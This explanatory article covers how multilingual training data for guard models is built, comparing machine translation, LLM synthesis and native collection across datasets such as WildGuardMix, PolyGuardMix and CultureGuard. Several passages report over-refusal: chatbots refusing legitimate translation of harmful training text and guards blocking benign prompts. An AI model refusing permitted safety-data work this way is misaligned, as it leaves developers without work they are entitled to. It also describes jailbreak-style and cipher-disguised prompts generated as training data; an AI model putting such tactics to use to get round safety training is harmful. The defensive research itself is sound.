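# Multilingual training data for guard models: translation, synthesis and native collection

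## What a guard model learns from and why non-English examples are scarce

A guard model is a classifier that labels a prompt to a language model, or the model's response, as harmful or safe. Chatbots are trained to refuse certain requests, and companies run guard models alongside them to stop some of what the chatbots fail to refuse. Many current guards are small language models that developers have trained further on tens or hundreds of thousands of labelled texts, most of them written in English or translated from it. But chatbots answer in dozens of languages. A developer who wants a guard that works in Thai or Hindi has to obtain labelled examples in that language or rely on English training, which carries over only in part.

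### Prompts, responses and refusals

A guard can label the user's prompt before the chatbot answers, and the chatbot's answer before the user sees it. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard for 17 languages that takes a prompt and, optionally, a response. It labels whether the prompt is harmful and which categories of harm it falls under, does the same for the response, and labels whether the response refuses the request. The categories come from a taxonomy, the list of harms that a dataset's labels follow. NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3*, a guard for nine languages, uses a taxonomy of 23 categories.

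A training row has much the same structure as that output. It holds a prompt, often a response, and a harmful-or-safe label. Some datasets also include the category, and some include a refusal label, which helps identify unnecessary refusals. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a Python process (a running program). One chatbot explains the command and another declines to help with violence. Both responses are harmless, so the harm label alone can't show an operator which chatbot refused a safe request.

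The Python question also shows why a training set needs benign examples that look harmful. A classifier learns whatever separates the two classes in its data. If "kill" appears only in harmful rows, the guard will flag the word alone. Rao and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 write benign prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as by using homonyms or figures of speech, and others that discuss a sensitive subject harmlessly. They also reworded benign prompts to look like jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training, so that a guard would not treat role-play or an elaborate set-up as proof of bad intent. The synthetic part of their dataset contains 15,778 harmful prompts in jailbreak style and 15,750 benign ones.

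A guard can block too many harmless prompts. Rao and colleagues tested several guards with Tulu-2, an open chatbot, using 2,000 harmful and 250 benign prompts in jailbreak style. Without a guard, the chatbot complied with 79.8% of the harmful prompts. With WildGuard, which they had trained on their own data, it complied with 2.4% and refused 0.4% of the benign prompts. With the "defensive" version of Aegis-Guard, an earlier guard, it complied with 12.4% and refused 16.0% of the benign prompts. The comparison favours WildGuard, because the test prompts came from the same generation method as much of its training data, and it does not isolate the effect of the benign training rows. It still shows that two guards can both stop most attacks but differ greatly in how often they block benign prompts.

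The words that have both harmless and offensive uses differ from one language to the next. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) mentions a Chinese word for the penis that is also used to praise someone with remarkable talent, and the word "banana", which in South-East Asia can be a slur for people of Asian descent who have adopted Western ways. A guard model for those speakers needs training examples of both uses of each word, which an English dataset is unlikely to contain.

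### Precision, recall, F1 and AUPRC

Suppose a test set holds ten prompts, four harmful (H) and six benign (B), and a guard model gives each one a probability of being harmful. Sorted from highest to lowest probability, the prompts are H H B H B H B B B B. The operator blocks the top five.

Precision is the share of blocked prompts that really are harmful: three of five, or 60%. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the guard catches: three of four, or 75%. Harmful F1 combines the two in their harmonic mean:

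F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 60 × 75 / (60 + 75) = 66.7

The score runs from 0 to 100, and the harmonic mean lies closer to the lower of the two figures than an ordinary average would. It still leaves out a lot. If the operator blocks only the top two prompts, precision rises to 100% and recall drops to 50%. F1 is again 66.7, though users would notice the difference at once. If the operator blocks the top six, F1 rises to 80, even though only the threshold has changed and the guard is the same.

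AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, does not depend on a chosen threshold. One goes down the sorted list, calculates precision and recall at every possible cut-off, and measures the area under the resulting curve. It is commonly computed by averaging the precision at each point where a harmful prompt appears. Here that is the average of 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/6, which gives 85.4 on the same 0 to 100 scale. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) uses AUPRC and takes the probabilities from the weight a guard puts on the words "safe" and "unsafe". Kumar and colleagues report F1, as does *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA's project to extend its English safety data to eight more languages. AUPRC and F1 measure different things, so a score of 85 on one is not comparable with 85 on the other.

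All of these scores are meaningful only if the labels are right. Label noise is the share of training examples whose label is wrong for the text. To estimate it, researchers usually ask several people to relabel a sample and count how often the dataset's label differs from the majority's. The estimate is always imprecise because people also disagree with each other. When three annotators labelled WildGuard's test data, their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.55 for harmful prompts and 0.50 for harmful responses.

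### The two English parents

Most of the multilingual training sets relevant here derive from one of two English datasets. The larger is WildGuardMix, which Rao and colleagues built at the Allen Institute for AI. Its training split has 86,759 rows, of which 48,783 are prompts alone and 37,976 are prompts with a response. Language models wrote roughly 87% of the rows. The team first generated plain requests across 13 kinds of harm, along with benign counterparts. It then extracted jailbreak tactics from logs of real conversations and combined two to seven tactics at a time to disguise the plain requests. To collect responses, it sent prompts to a range of language models with an added instruction to either refuse or comply.

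The rest comes from people. Rao and colleagues took 9,491 prompts that annotators had written for older safety datasets and 1,888 from logged conversations between real users and language models. The logged prompts make up barely 2% of the rows. But training without them lowered F1 on ToxicChat, a test set of real user prompts, by 10.3 points, which suggests that synthetic prompts miss something about how users write.

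GPT-4 checked and relabelled much of the synthetic material. In an audit of 500 items, its labels matched the human majority on 92% of items for harmful prompts, 82% for harmful responses and 95% for refusals. Nearly a fifth of the labels for response harm may therefore be open to dispute even before translation. The in-the-wild prompts carry labels from OpenAI's moderation service, which scored an F1 of only 25.4 on ToxicChat in the same paper. There are few of these prompts, so labelling errors in them probably have little effect.

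NVIDIA built the other parent dataset, Aegis 2.0, partly because of WildGuardMix's shortcomings. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aegis2.0* that OpenAI's terms limit commercial use of text from GPT-4, and that WildGuardMix's training rows have no category labels. Aegis 2.0 has 34,248 rows, of which 16,880 contain only a prompt and 17,368 also contain a response. The prompts come from existing collections, including Anthropic's dialogues on helpfulness and harmlessness and a set of jailbreaks that circulated online. Mistral-7B, an early open model that seldom refused, wrote most of the responses, and Google's Gemma-2-27B added 5,200 refusals. The taxonomy has 12 core categories and nine finer ones, which the team created from annotators' free-text notes on harms that fit no other category.

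Twelve annotators, all living in the United States, labelled Aegis 2.0 over six months. Each conversation received at least three judgements, and agreement was about 74%. Because the annotators labelled whole conversations, their labels did not always fit the responses. A harmful request followed by a polite refusal counts as a harmful conversation, but the refusal itself is safe. Ghosh and colleagues gave those cases to an LLM jury, in which three language models label the same text and the majority label is kept.

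The team tested the effect of the labels with an ablation, an experiment that changes one ingredient to see what it contributes. When the team trained on the conversation labels instead of the jury's, F1 on responses fell from 75.3 to 51.1 on WildGuardMix's test split and from 78.9 to 52.1 on XSTest, a set built to catch exaggerated caution. The texts were the same in both runs, so the drop came from the wrong labels. However, the team picked its jury by how closely the jurors' labels matched those of the WildGuard model, so the two parents are less independent than they look.

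Many later datasets and guards build on WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0. Kumar and colleagues' training set, PolyGuardMix, has 1.91 million rows, of which 1.47 million are machine translations of WildGuardMix. According to *SEA-Guard* (2026), SEALS, a safety test set for South-East Asian languages, is a Google Translate version of WildGuardMix that no human checked. NVIDIA has renamed Aegis 2.0 to Nemotron-Content-Safety-Dataset-V2, and Joshi and colleagues expanded it to 386,661 rows in nine languages. A guard that NVIDIA (2026) released in June still uses the Aegis 2.0 taxonomy by default. A Hindi or Arabic guard built on Aegis 2.0 therefore starts from an American company's list of harms and the judgements of a dozen US residents.

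### Why so little exists in other languages

Non-English examples are scarce partly because safety research focuses on English. Yong and colleagues reviewed nearly 300 safety papers published between 2020 and 2024 at the main computational linguistics conferences and workshops. English appeared almost ten times as often as Chinese, the second most common language. English-only papers outnumbered papers on other or multiple languages by five in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. About half of the English-only papers never named the language they studied. Datasets follow the same pattern. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a systematic review by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), concludes that most of the world's languages lack the large annotated datasets on which most safety methods rely.

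Another reason is the expense of hiring expert annotators in every region, according to Joshi and colleagues. The Aegis 2.0 project needed a dozen trained people to work through disturbing text for half a year, and it covered only one language. Some companies have multilingual data but keep it private. Meta, for example, has not released the internal dataset it uses to train its Llama Guard models.

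For languages other than English, researchers have mostly published test sets, which are too small to train on. Mustafa and Wu reviewed 37 benchmarks from 2019 to 2026 with a bearing on multilingual safety and found them still designed largely for English-dominant settings. In *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) name the scarcity of matched examples across languages as one of the main limits on current jailbreak defences.

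Developers have four ways to obtain non-English examples. They can machine-translate an English dataset and keep its labels, as Kumar and colleagues did. They can have a language model produce synthetic examples, either from scratch or by cultural adaptation, which means rewriting an existing example so that its people, places and customs fit the target culture. They can use native collection, which means gathering or commissioning examples that native speakers write or judge. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid speakers of eight languages to write harmful prompts. Finally, developers can reuse posts and comments that other researchers have labelled for hate speech or toxicity, which exist in Ukrainian, Thai and Portuguese, among other languages.

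### The test sets

Comparisons between these methods rely on a few multilingual test sets, whose makers also had to choose between translating existing text and writing new text. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, which was made from 315 English prompts. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) introduced XSafety, which unusually came from a mostly Chinese source. *RTP-LX* (2024) covers toxic language, and *Lost in Localization* (2025) introduced RabakBench, a test set for Singapore.

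| Test set | How its makers got the non-English texts |
|---|---|
| PolyGuardPrompts | Machine-translated from WildGuardMix's English test split |
| RTP-LX | Human-translated with freedom to adapt; part of it targets culture-specific language |
| MultiJail | Human-translated from English by native speakers |
| XSafety | Machine-translated, then corrected by professional translators |
| Aya Red-teaming | Natively written |
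| SEA-SafeguardBench | Three subsets: machine-translated and then edited by people; natively written; human-translated |
| RabakBench | Local forum texts, with machine translations and human validation |

Scores on these test sets can be misleading. PolyGuardPrompts and PolyGuardMix come from the two halves of the same English dataset, so a guard trained on PolyGuardMix has an advantage on PolyGuardPrompts. MultiJail and XSafety were built to test whether chatbots answer unsafely, so Kumar and colleagues had to add harm labels to the prompts before scoring guards on them. Aya Red-teaming, like MultiJail, consists of prompts that people chose or wrote because they were harmful. When every prompt in a test set is harmful, precision is always 100%, and a guard that blocked every message would get a perfect F1.

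## The case for machine-translating English safety datasets

The simplest way to get a Thai training set is to machine-translate an English one and keep the labels. Twelve annotators spent six months on the English dataset Aegis 2.0, and nobody has to repeat that work for Thai if the translations keep the meaning of the original text. The developer then pays only for the translation. Kumar and colleagues kept that cost low by using translation models with openly available weights.

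English labels are probably also better than those a machine could produce directly in most other languages. To assign harm categories to English text, Kumar and colleagues used both GPT-4o and Llama Guard 3, Meta's guard model, and compared the answers. For conversations in other languages, they used GPT-4o alone because Llama Guard 3 performed poorly on them. Labelling the text before translating it lets a developer use the models in the language where they are most reliable.

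Translation also makes it easier to apply one policy in every language, because a translated dataset keeps the same topics and the same proportion of harmful to benign examples. That proportion affects what a guard learns. When Astroware built *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a guard with training data in 46 languages, it at first translated only harmful prompts. The guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near certainty. Astroware then translated each harmful prompt together with a benign one on the same topic, so that every script appeared under both labels. Teams that collect data separately in each language have to create that balance themselves.

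Kumar and colleagues warn that mistranslation can change how toxic a text is. Translation also can't add examples of harms that the English dataset lacks. If the English examples don't include "banana" used as a slur, the Thai translations won't either.

### How Kumar and colleagues built PolyGuardMix

The team translated the English training rows of WildGuardMix, which gave 1.47 million rows in 17 languages, including the originals. Another 0.43 million rows come from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, two large logs of conversations between real users and chatbots. These needed no translation because users had written them in many languages.

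The team labelled the English rows before translating them. WildGuardMix already had harmful-or-safe labels but no categories, so Llama Guard 3 and GPT-4o each assigned categories from a taxonomy published by the industry consortium MLCommons. Where their categories differed, the team chose the final labels using WildGuardMix's own labels and the output of Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model from Meta. The larger model tended to flag more violations, so harm categories appear more often in the final labels than in those of Llama Guard 3 or GPT-4o.

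The team then copied each row's labels to its 16 translations. This avoided labeling each translation separately, but it also meant that one wrong English label produced 17 wrong rows. WildGuardMix contained wrong labels, especially for responses.

GPT-4o alone labelled the logged conversations. Sex crimes and sexual content were the most common harm categories in the logs, whereas non-violent crimes and hate were the most common in WildGuardMix.

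The team compared TowerInstruct-7B, an open language model fine-tuned for translation, with NLLB-3.3B, an open, dedicated translation system from Meta that covers far more languages. GPT-4o graded their translations of WildGuardMix's 1,725 test items as entirely correct, almost correct or bad. TowerInstruct produced fewer bad translations of prompts in all nine non-English languages it supports. In Chinese, for example, it produced 162, compared with 401 for NLLB. In Hindi, which TowerInstruct does not support, it produced 1,691, compared with 69 for NLLB. The team therefore used TowerInstruct for Chinese, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish, and NLLB for Arabic, Czech, Hindi, Japanese, Polish, Swedish and Thai.

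The choice was less clear-cut for chatbot responses. NLLB produced more entirely correct translations than TowerInstruct in eight of the nine languages, but it also produced more bad ones in eight of the nine. In Spanish, NLLB translated 858 responses entirely correctly and 441 badly, while TowerInstruct translated 583 entirely correctly and 85 badly. TowerInstruct looks like the safer choice if a garbled response harms a guard's training more than a slightly clumsy one. That is not certain, because when Kumar and colleagues removed poor translations from the training data, one of their guards improved and another got worse on most tests.

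Some texts were too long for the models, so a script split each text into chunks, the translation model translated them separately, and the script joined the results. Because the model translates each chunk without the earlier ones, it can mistranslate a word whose meaning depends on them. Even so, when human raters checked a small sample, their majority verdicts on the English text and its translation nearly always agreed.

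### How well the resulting guards performed

Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned three models, called PolyGuard, on PolyGuardMix. They compared these models with existing guards on their own test set, PolyGuardPrompts, and on RTP-LX, XSafety, MultiJail and a moderation test set from OpenAI, each in English and other languages. The table shows harmful F1.

| Guard | PolyGuardPrompts: prompts | PolyGuardPrompts: responses | Outside test sets: average |
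|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard (Qwen2.5-7B) | 87.1 | 74.1 | 74.9 |
| PolyGuard (Ministral-8B) | 86.0 | 73.8 | 73.9 |
| PolyGuard (Qwen2.5-0.5B) | 83.8 | 66.8 | 70.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 68.0 | 65.7 | 61.0 |
| Aegis-Defensive | 66.5 | – | 70.5 |
| Google's moderation service | – | – | 67.4 |

The best PolyGuard model beats Llama Guard 3 by 19 points at classifying prompts on PolyGuardPrompts, the test that favours it most. GPT-4o translated this test in three passes, drafting a translation, listing possible errors and then revising the draft. A different model translated the training data, but the English source text for both has the same origin and style.

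PolyGuard's lead over the best rival shrinks to about four points on the outside test sets, and it shrinks further without the English scores. PolyGuard averages 66.3 across its six multilingual results, against 64.3 for Google's service. It did better on MultiJail (86.4 against 80.9, with one version of the labels) but worse on XSafety (35.3 against 41.8). Even these comparisons may slightly favour PolyGuard, because GPT-4o labelled both MultiJail and XSafety as well as much of PolyGuard's training data.

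Kumar and colleagues also measured recall on several collections of toxic text. PolyGuard caught only 46.5% of toxic Thai tweets despite being trained on Thai, but 65.2% of toxic Ukrainian posts without any Ukrainian training. Some of the tweets may be rude without breaking the policy PolyGuard learned, so not every miss is a failure of translation. But training on a lot of translated Thai data did not teach PolyGuard to recognise how people insult each other in Thai on social media.

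The more convincing evidence for translation is how much guards' performance drops outside English. On the test set of the first Aegis dataset, PolyGuard's F1 fell from 87.9 in English to 83.0 in translation. Two guards with English-centred training data dropped more, Aegis-Defensive from 83.9 to 75.2 and MD-Judge from 83.0 to 42.5.

Alibaba's Qwen team reports a still larger difference between WildGuard and PolyGuard on RTP-LX in its *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). WildGuard was trained on the English WildGuardMix, and PolyGuard mostly on translations of it. WildGuard scored slightly higher in English (93.9 against 91.2), but much lower in Arabic (17.3 against 84.9) and on average across 40 languages (43.9 against 80.9). People translated and adapted RTP-LX from English material outside WildGuardMix, so the benchmark did not favor PolyGuard. The comparison does not isolate the effect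 of translation, because the two guards use different base models and PolyGuard was also trained on the logged conversations. However, those differences seem unlikely to explain all of the 68-point gap in Arabic.

### Qwen3Guard and SEALGuard

The Qwen team translated training data for its guard model, Qwen3Guard, because multilingual safety data was scarce. The team assembled more than 1.19 million examples, some labelled by people and others synthetic, and used Alibaba's translation model Qwen-MT to translate the original material into 15 additional languages. It then checked for outputs that mixed languages, used a language model to judge the translations, and had people review a random sample.

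Chinese makes up 26.6% of the finished dataset and English 21.9%, which suggests the team translated from Chinese as well as English. Korean follows at 9.9%, Indonesian and Russian at 5.4% each, Japanese at 4.8% and Arabic at 4.7%. German, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Italian and Thai each make up 2.5% to 3.0%, and other languages total 5.6%. On PolyGuardPrompts responses, the 4-billion-parameter version scored 78.1, four points above the best PolyGuard model. On RTP-LX, the 8-billion-parameter version averaged 85.0, also about four points higher.

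Qwen3Guard's results also complicate the claim that a translated dataset applies one policy in every language. The guard sorts text into safe, controversial and unsafe, and an operator can choose whether to block the controversial class. When the 8-billion-parameter model blocked it, the F1 scores on RTP-LX were close, at 92.1 in English and 88.4 in Arabic. When it allowed controversial text, the scores fell to 74.8 in English and 43.5 in Arabic. The model apparently labelled much more of the harmful Arabic text controversial rather than unsafe. RTP-LX's Arabic translators may have softened some of that text, but an operator who chose the looser setting would in practice be running a more permissive policy in Arabic than in English.

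*SEALGuard* (Shan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used translation on a much smaller scale, for languages that PolyGuard mostly leaves out. The team collected 29,604 English prompts: 18,846 safe prompts from Alpaca, a general collection of chatbot instructions; 8,959 unsafe prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset; and 1,799 jailbreaks that the team had made from harmful requests in four other datasets. They used Google Translate to translate all the prompts into Burmese, Chinese, Indonesian, Khmer, Lao, Malay, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. This appears to be the dataset that *SEA-Guard* calls SEALS and describes as a translation of WildGuardMix, but *SEALGuard* lists different sources.

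The team trained on only 5% of the data, or 14,800 rows, with about 1,480 prompts in each of ten languages. It kept every translation of a prompt in the same split, so no test prompt appeared in the training data in another language. The base model, SeaLLMs-v3-7B-Chat, is a chatbot for South-East Asian languages. Fine-tuning raised its F1 score from 25.8 to 98.1, about 34 points above Llama Guard 3. A version with 1.5 billion parameters reached 97.3.

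These figures are weaker evidence than they seem of how a guard would perform in use. All the safe prompts, and none of the unsafe ones, come from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions. A classifier could therefore score well by learning to recognise Alpaca's style and subjects, without having to separate a harmful question about poison from a harmless one. Google Translate produced both the training and the test prompts, and Shan and Yang list its accuracy among the threats to their findings. The experiment does show that a model already trained on Khmer or Lao can learn a classification task from very few translated examples.

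Jailbreaks are also difficult to translate. Some of SEALGuard's jailbreaks hide a request in a cipher or in programming code, and the team wrote them in English before running them through Google Translate. For *HaloGuard 1.0*, Astroware translated only plain harmful prompts and their benign counterparts, because it considered its jailbreak framings specific to English and their labels less reliable. It then applied encodings and formatting tricks to the translations, using only those that work in each script.

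### PolyGuardMix in late 2026

As recently as November, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) used PolyGuardMix in *HaloGuard 2.0* to train HaloGuard 2.0-Poly, a guard of only 0.8 billion parameters. It reads a chatbot's response word by word and can stop it partway through. They dropped the 830,180 rows that have no response and set 25,000 aside, which left 1,055,192 for training. The guard reached an F1 of 83.1 on PolyGuardPrompts responses, compared with 78.1 for the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard, the best baseline with the same test labels. OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-Safeguard scored 80.0 on a slightly different version of the test.

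Translated data accounts for only part of that score. Trained on PolyGuardMix alone, the guard scored 64.9, slightly below Llama Guard 3 and close to the smallest PolyGuard model. Lenin and colleagues then collected its errors on PolyGuardPrompts, generated new training examples based on them, trained the guard further and averaged the old and new weights, which added 18.2 points. None of the test's prompt-response pairs appears in PolyGuardMix, but because the additional training targeted errors on the test, the 83.1 probably overstates how well the guard would do on a new one, even setting aside the test's origin in the English WildGuardMix.

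Performance was also uneven across languages. Lenin and colleagues report 87.1 in English and an average of 85.5 in ten other European languages, but 73.9 in Thai and 64.2 in Hindi, where the guard missed 22% of harmful responses. Poor translation is unlikely to explain the Hindi score, because GPT-4o had graded 1,286 of NLLB's 1,725 Hindi responses as entirely correct, more than for any of the nine languages in which Kumar and colleagues compared the two translators. A base model this small may be weaker in Hindi than in German.

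Astroware's earlier guard, HaloGuard 1.0, offers somewhat better evidence that translation works, because its developers did not train it on PolyGuardMix. They used language models to write an English dataset, then translated it. On the prompts of PolyGuardPrompts, the 4-billion-parameter version scored 88.0 and the 0.8-billion version 86.1, against 87.1 for the best PolyGuard model. However, HaloGuard's developers used training prompts from WildGuardMix, the test's source, as models of style and as difficult examples.

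### Translators that refuse

Astroware translated with general-purpose language models, while Kumar and colleagues used models built or fine-tuned for translation. Developers train general-purpose chatbots to refuse harmful requests, so these models sometimes refuse to translate them. This is a problem for guard datasets because harmful requests may make up half of the training data.

Dedicated translation systems usually do not refuse to translate harmful text. Meta's NLLB team wrote in *No Language Left Behind* (2022) that a general-purpose system should translate any text adequately, including toxic language, and should not add toxicity. Guard models need training data translated this way, so that harmful prompts stay equally harmful and benign ones stay benign.

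How often language models refuse to translate depends on the model, the text and the target language. According to *MultiSlav* (2025), GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 0.55% of translations of a standard set of ordinary sentences, and Google's PaLM-2 for 0.12%. One sentence, about an apartment that exploded when an official arrived, was translated into Polish but triggered the content filter when the target language was Czech. Rougher text produces more refusals. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B refused up to 8% of requests on two collections of user-written text when told to preserve profanity. In 2026, Astroware encountered refusal rates of 5% to 20% per language on harmful prompts, with the higher rates in low-resource languages.

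Almost all of these losses are harmful examples, which upsets the balance that translation is supposed to provide. A language with many refusals ends up with too many benign rows. In an early build of Astroware's dataset, benign translations grew to roughly 66% of the pool, and the guard began to miss harmful prompts in English as well. In response, Astroware capped the number of rows from each language and protected the English rows.

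A refusal can also be mistaken for a translation and added to the dataset. At Astroware, a refusal in Swahili passed a filter that looked for English phrases and entered the data labelled as harmless. The company now converts each translation into a numerical representation of its meaning and compares it with 16 typical refusals in several languages. Refusals had similarity scores of 0.85 to 0.95, where 1 means identical, and real translations scored 0.40 to 0.61, so a cut-off of 0.72 separates them well.

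Some models translate harmful prompts but soften them, so Astroware had another language model check whether each translation was still as specific and as harmful as the original. The check worked badly in some languages. In an Amharic trial, it rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review had found accurate. The company switched it off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, so the harmful examples in those languages are less protected against softening than the rest.

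One way to avoid refusals is to send only the harmful text to a conventional translator. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) did this to prepare chatbot data. A guard model picked out the unsafe examples, about 5% of the total, and Google Cloud's translator handled them. This would be risky when training a guard, because if one system translates the harmful examples and another the benign ones, the classifier can learn to tell the two translators apart. Lenin and colleagues had a similar problem with English responses in an early dataset, where the safe and unsafe versions came from different language models. The share of matched pairs that their guard sorted correctly rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its average F1 on outside benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. They attribute part of that gap to the guard having learned the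 models' styles.

It is safer to use one translator for both classes, and a language model can do this with the right training. For *Translate, then Detect* (2025), researchers at Meta wanted to translate online comments into English before checking them for toxicity, but Llama 3.1 8B kept refusing. Fine-tuning it on translation examples from TowerBlocks, the dataset used to train TowerInstruct, reduced refusals in all 17 languages. Annotators then checked a sample of texts in five languages for which a detector had flagged the original model's output as a refusal. The fine-tuned model had translated all of them. Toxicity detection improved in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly those with plenty of digital text.

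## The case for generating examples with language models

A translated dataset can cover only the subjects in its English source. A developer who generates examples with a language model can also cover subjects that no English dataset mentions. For example, they can ask for a harmful prompt in Thai about a Thai festival, and then for a benign prompt about the same festival. The developer chooses the language, the culture, the category of harm and the label.

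This control helps even with subjects that English datasets cover well. A developer can ask for equal numbers of harmful and benign examples in every language, a balance that Astroware had to restore in HaloGuard's translated data. They can also ask for more examples like those the current guard gets wrong.

The drawback is that a generated example's label describes the text the developer requested, whereas a translated example's label was given to an existing English text by a person or a model. The generating model may write something milder or harsher than requested, or refuse, so developers who generate data put much of their effort into checking it.

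Four projects depart from the English source to different degrees. NVIDIA's CultureGuard rewrites some English examples and translates the rest. MrGuard and DuoGuard start with existing examples but write new versions in the target language. SEA-Guard starts with a list of countries and topics rather than examples.

### CultureGuard: rewriting in English, then translating

Joshi and colleagues started with the English rows of Aegis 2.0. They had a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, NVIDIA's version of Llama 3.1, mark as cultural any text that mentioned traditions, practices or language peculiar to one region or group, whether the text was polite or offensive. A question about how to rob a house counts as generic, while a request for another joke about Jews counts as cultural because the joke might mean little in India. GPT-4o, which the team used as a check, agreed with 95.3% of these decisions.

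The team translated generic rows directly. For cultural rows, it first had Mixtral-8x22B, an open model from the French company Mistral, write a version for each target culture. Mixtral changed names, places, idioms, festivals, food and clothing, but was instructed to keep the message and intent without softening anything. In one Indian version, the user asks for a joke about Sardars, a common name for Sikh men. The team had Mixtral rewrite the rows in English because it considered open models weaker in other languages. It chose Mixtral because the model did not refuse to rewrite harmful text and its licence placed no restrictions on the work.

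Rewriting can change how harmful a text is, so four LLMs then labelled each new version: the Nemotron model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, the PolyGuard guard model and the English guard that NVIDIA had trained on Aegis 2.0. The team kept a new version only if the majority label matched the label of the English original.

This rule removes many mistakes, but it also removes some of the examples that a culturally aware guard needs most. A rude joke about a king is unremarkable in Britain but can be a crime in Thailand. Suppose Mixtral turned a benign joke about the British king into one about the Thai king, and the jury labelled the new version harmful. The pipeline would delete the row, although relabelling it would have produced a useful example. If the jury labelled the new version benign, the row would stay in the dataset with the wrong label.

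The rewrites were of moderate quality. GPT-4o gave them an average of 3.74 out of 5 for cultural relevance and authenticity. Mixtral sometimes returned the text unchanged or replaced only superficial details.

The team then translated everything into Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Spanish and Thai with Google Cloud's translation service, which performed best of the services they compared and did not refuse harmful text. A final round of filtering removed poor translations and rows whose safety label changed after back-translation.

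The finished dataset also includes a set of synthetic jailbreaks. NVIDIA's red-teamers had Mixtral-8x7B write prompts for every main category in the taxonomy, using human-written prompts and published crime data from Princeton to guide its style. Mixtral-8x22B answered the prompts, and the same four jurors labelled the results. The team kept a pair only if the majority label matched Qwen3-235B's, which gave that model a veto. The team collected 10,000 examples in English and then translated them, whereas Astroware had avoided translating its own jailbreaks.

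The jailbreaks helped most on a test set that the team made in the same way. Adding them to the training data raised harmful F1 on that set from 88.5 to 91.5 for prompts and from 92.0 to 94.6 for responses. Across the team's main test sets, the average rose only from 82.8 to 83.1. The smaller gain is the better measure of the jailbreaks' usefulness, because a guard trained on jailbreaks generated by Mixtral may recognise Mixtral's style as well as the attacks.

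With every component included, CultureGuard averaged 84.17 on eight scores from six test sets, against 83.10 for the PolyGuard model based on Qwen2.5-7B. Each guard had an advantage on its own project's test set. On the other four, CultureGuard's lead was larger, 87.7 to 85.2, but two of them, MultiJail and Aya Red-teaming, contain only harmful prompts, which favours a guard that flags more text. Most of the overall lead appeared only after the final filtering, and cultural rewriting alone added about one point. Still, NVIDIA matched PolyGuard with a dataset about a fifth the size of PolyGuardMix and without labels from GPT-4o, which Joshi and colleagues considered an obstacle to commercial use.

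CultureGuard uses Mixtral to rewrite existing rows, so the dataset gains new settings but few new subjects, and it keeps the harm categories of Aegis 2.0. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that this can miss harms specific to one culture. Because the rewriting happens in English, it also can't produce puns, slang or insults that exist only in the target language.

### MrGuard: variants that are hard to translate

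For MrGuard, a guard model from 2025, a language model rewrites seed examples (existing labelled texts) in the target language. The variants it writes depend on local culture and on the wording of the language. A good variant, such as a threat phrased as a local idiom, would be hard for a translator to produce from English.

The developers first fine-tune the guard on this material. They then train it further with a form of reinforcement learning, in which the guard writes several answers to the same input and training favours those that score above their average. The examples follow a planned order of difficulty. The guard explains its labels and can do so in several languages, which could help a moderator who does not know why a phrase is offensive.

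Each generated example still takes its subject and label from the seed. The method gives the model more freedom than translation does, so there are more ways for the text to stop matching its label.

### DuoGuard: training a generator against the classifier

A generator that writes thousands of easy examples teaches a guard little. For DuoGuard, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, trained the generator to write examples that the current classifier labels wrongly, and then trained the classifier on those examples. (This team is not the one that made MultiJail, whose first author is also called Deng.)

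The generator is Dolphin, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 whose developers removed its tendency to refuse. The classifier, Qwen2.5-0.5B, is much smaller. The seed data is about two million texts from open datasets, including WildGuardMix and several hate-speech collections. English makes up 81.4% of it, French 8.9%, Spanish 5.2% and German 4.5%. The team added ordinary medical and legal questions as benign examples and removed some of the harmful texts that contained "kill" or "suicide", so that the classifier would not rely on those words.

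Let x be a seed text with label y, and let x̃ be the version that the generator writes in the target language. The classifier, with parameters θ, gives the seed's label a probability of p_θ(y | x̃). The generator, with parameters φ, writes x̃ with probability p_φ(x̃ | x, y), and p_ref is the same probability before any training. The objective is:

min over θ, max over φ: E[−log p_θ(y | x̃)] − β × KL(p_φ ‖ p_ref)

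The first term is the classifier's average loss. The loss on an example is 0.11 if the classifier gives the seed's label a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gives a probability of 0.1. Training the classifier lowers the average loss, and training the generator raises it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the generator has moved from its original behaviour, and β sets the penalty for moving.

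For a fixed classifier, the best generator has a simple form:

p_φ(x̃ | x, y) ∝ p_ref(x̃ | x, y) × p_θ(y | x̃)^(−1/β)

For example, the original generator might be equally likely to write two texts, while the classifier gives the seed's label a probability of 0.1 on the difficult one and 0.9 on the easy one. With β = 1, the trained generator is nine times as likely to write the difficult text as the easy one. With β = 10, it is only about 1.25 times as likely.

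In practice, the team repeated the following loop:

1. The generator writes eight versions of each seed text, with one instruction for harmful seeds and another for safe ones.
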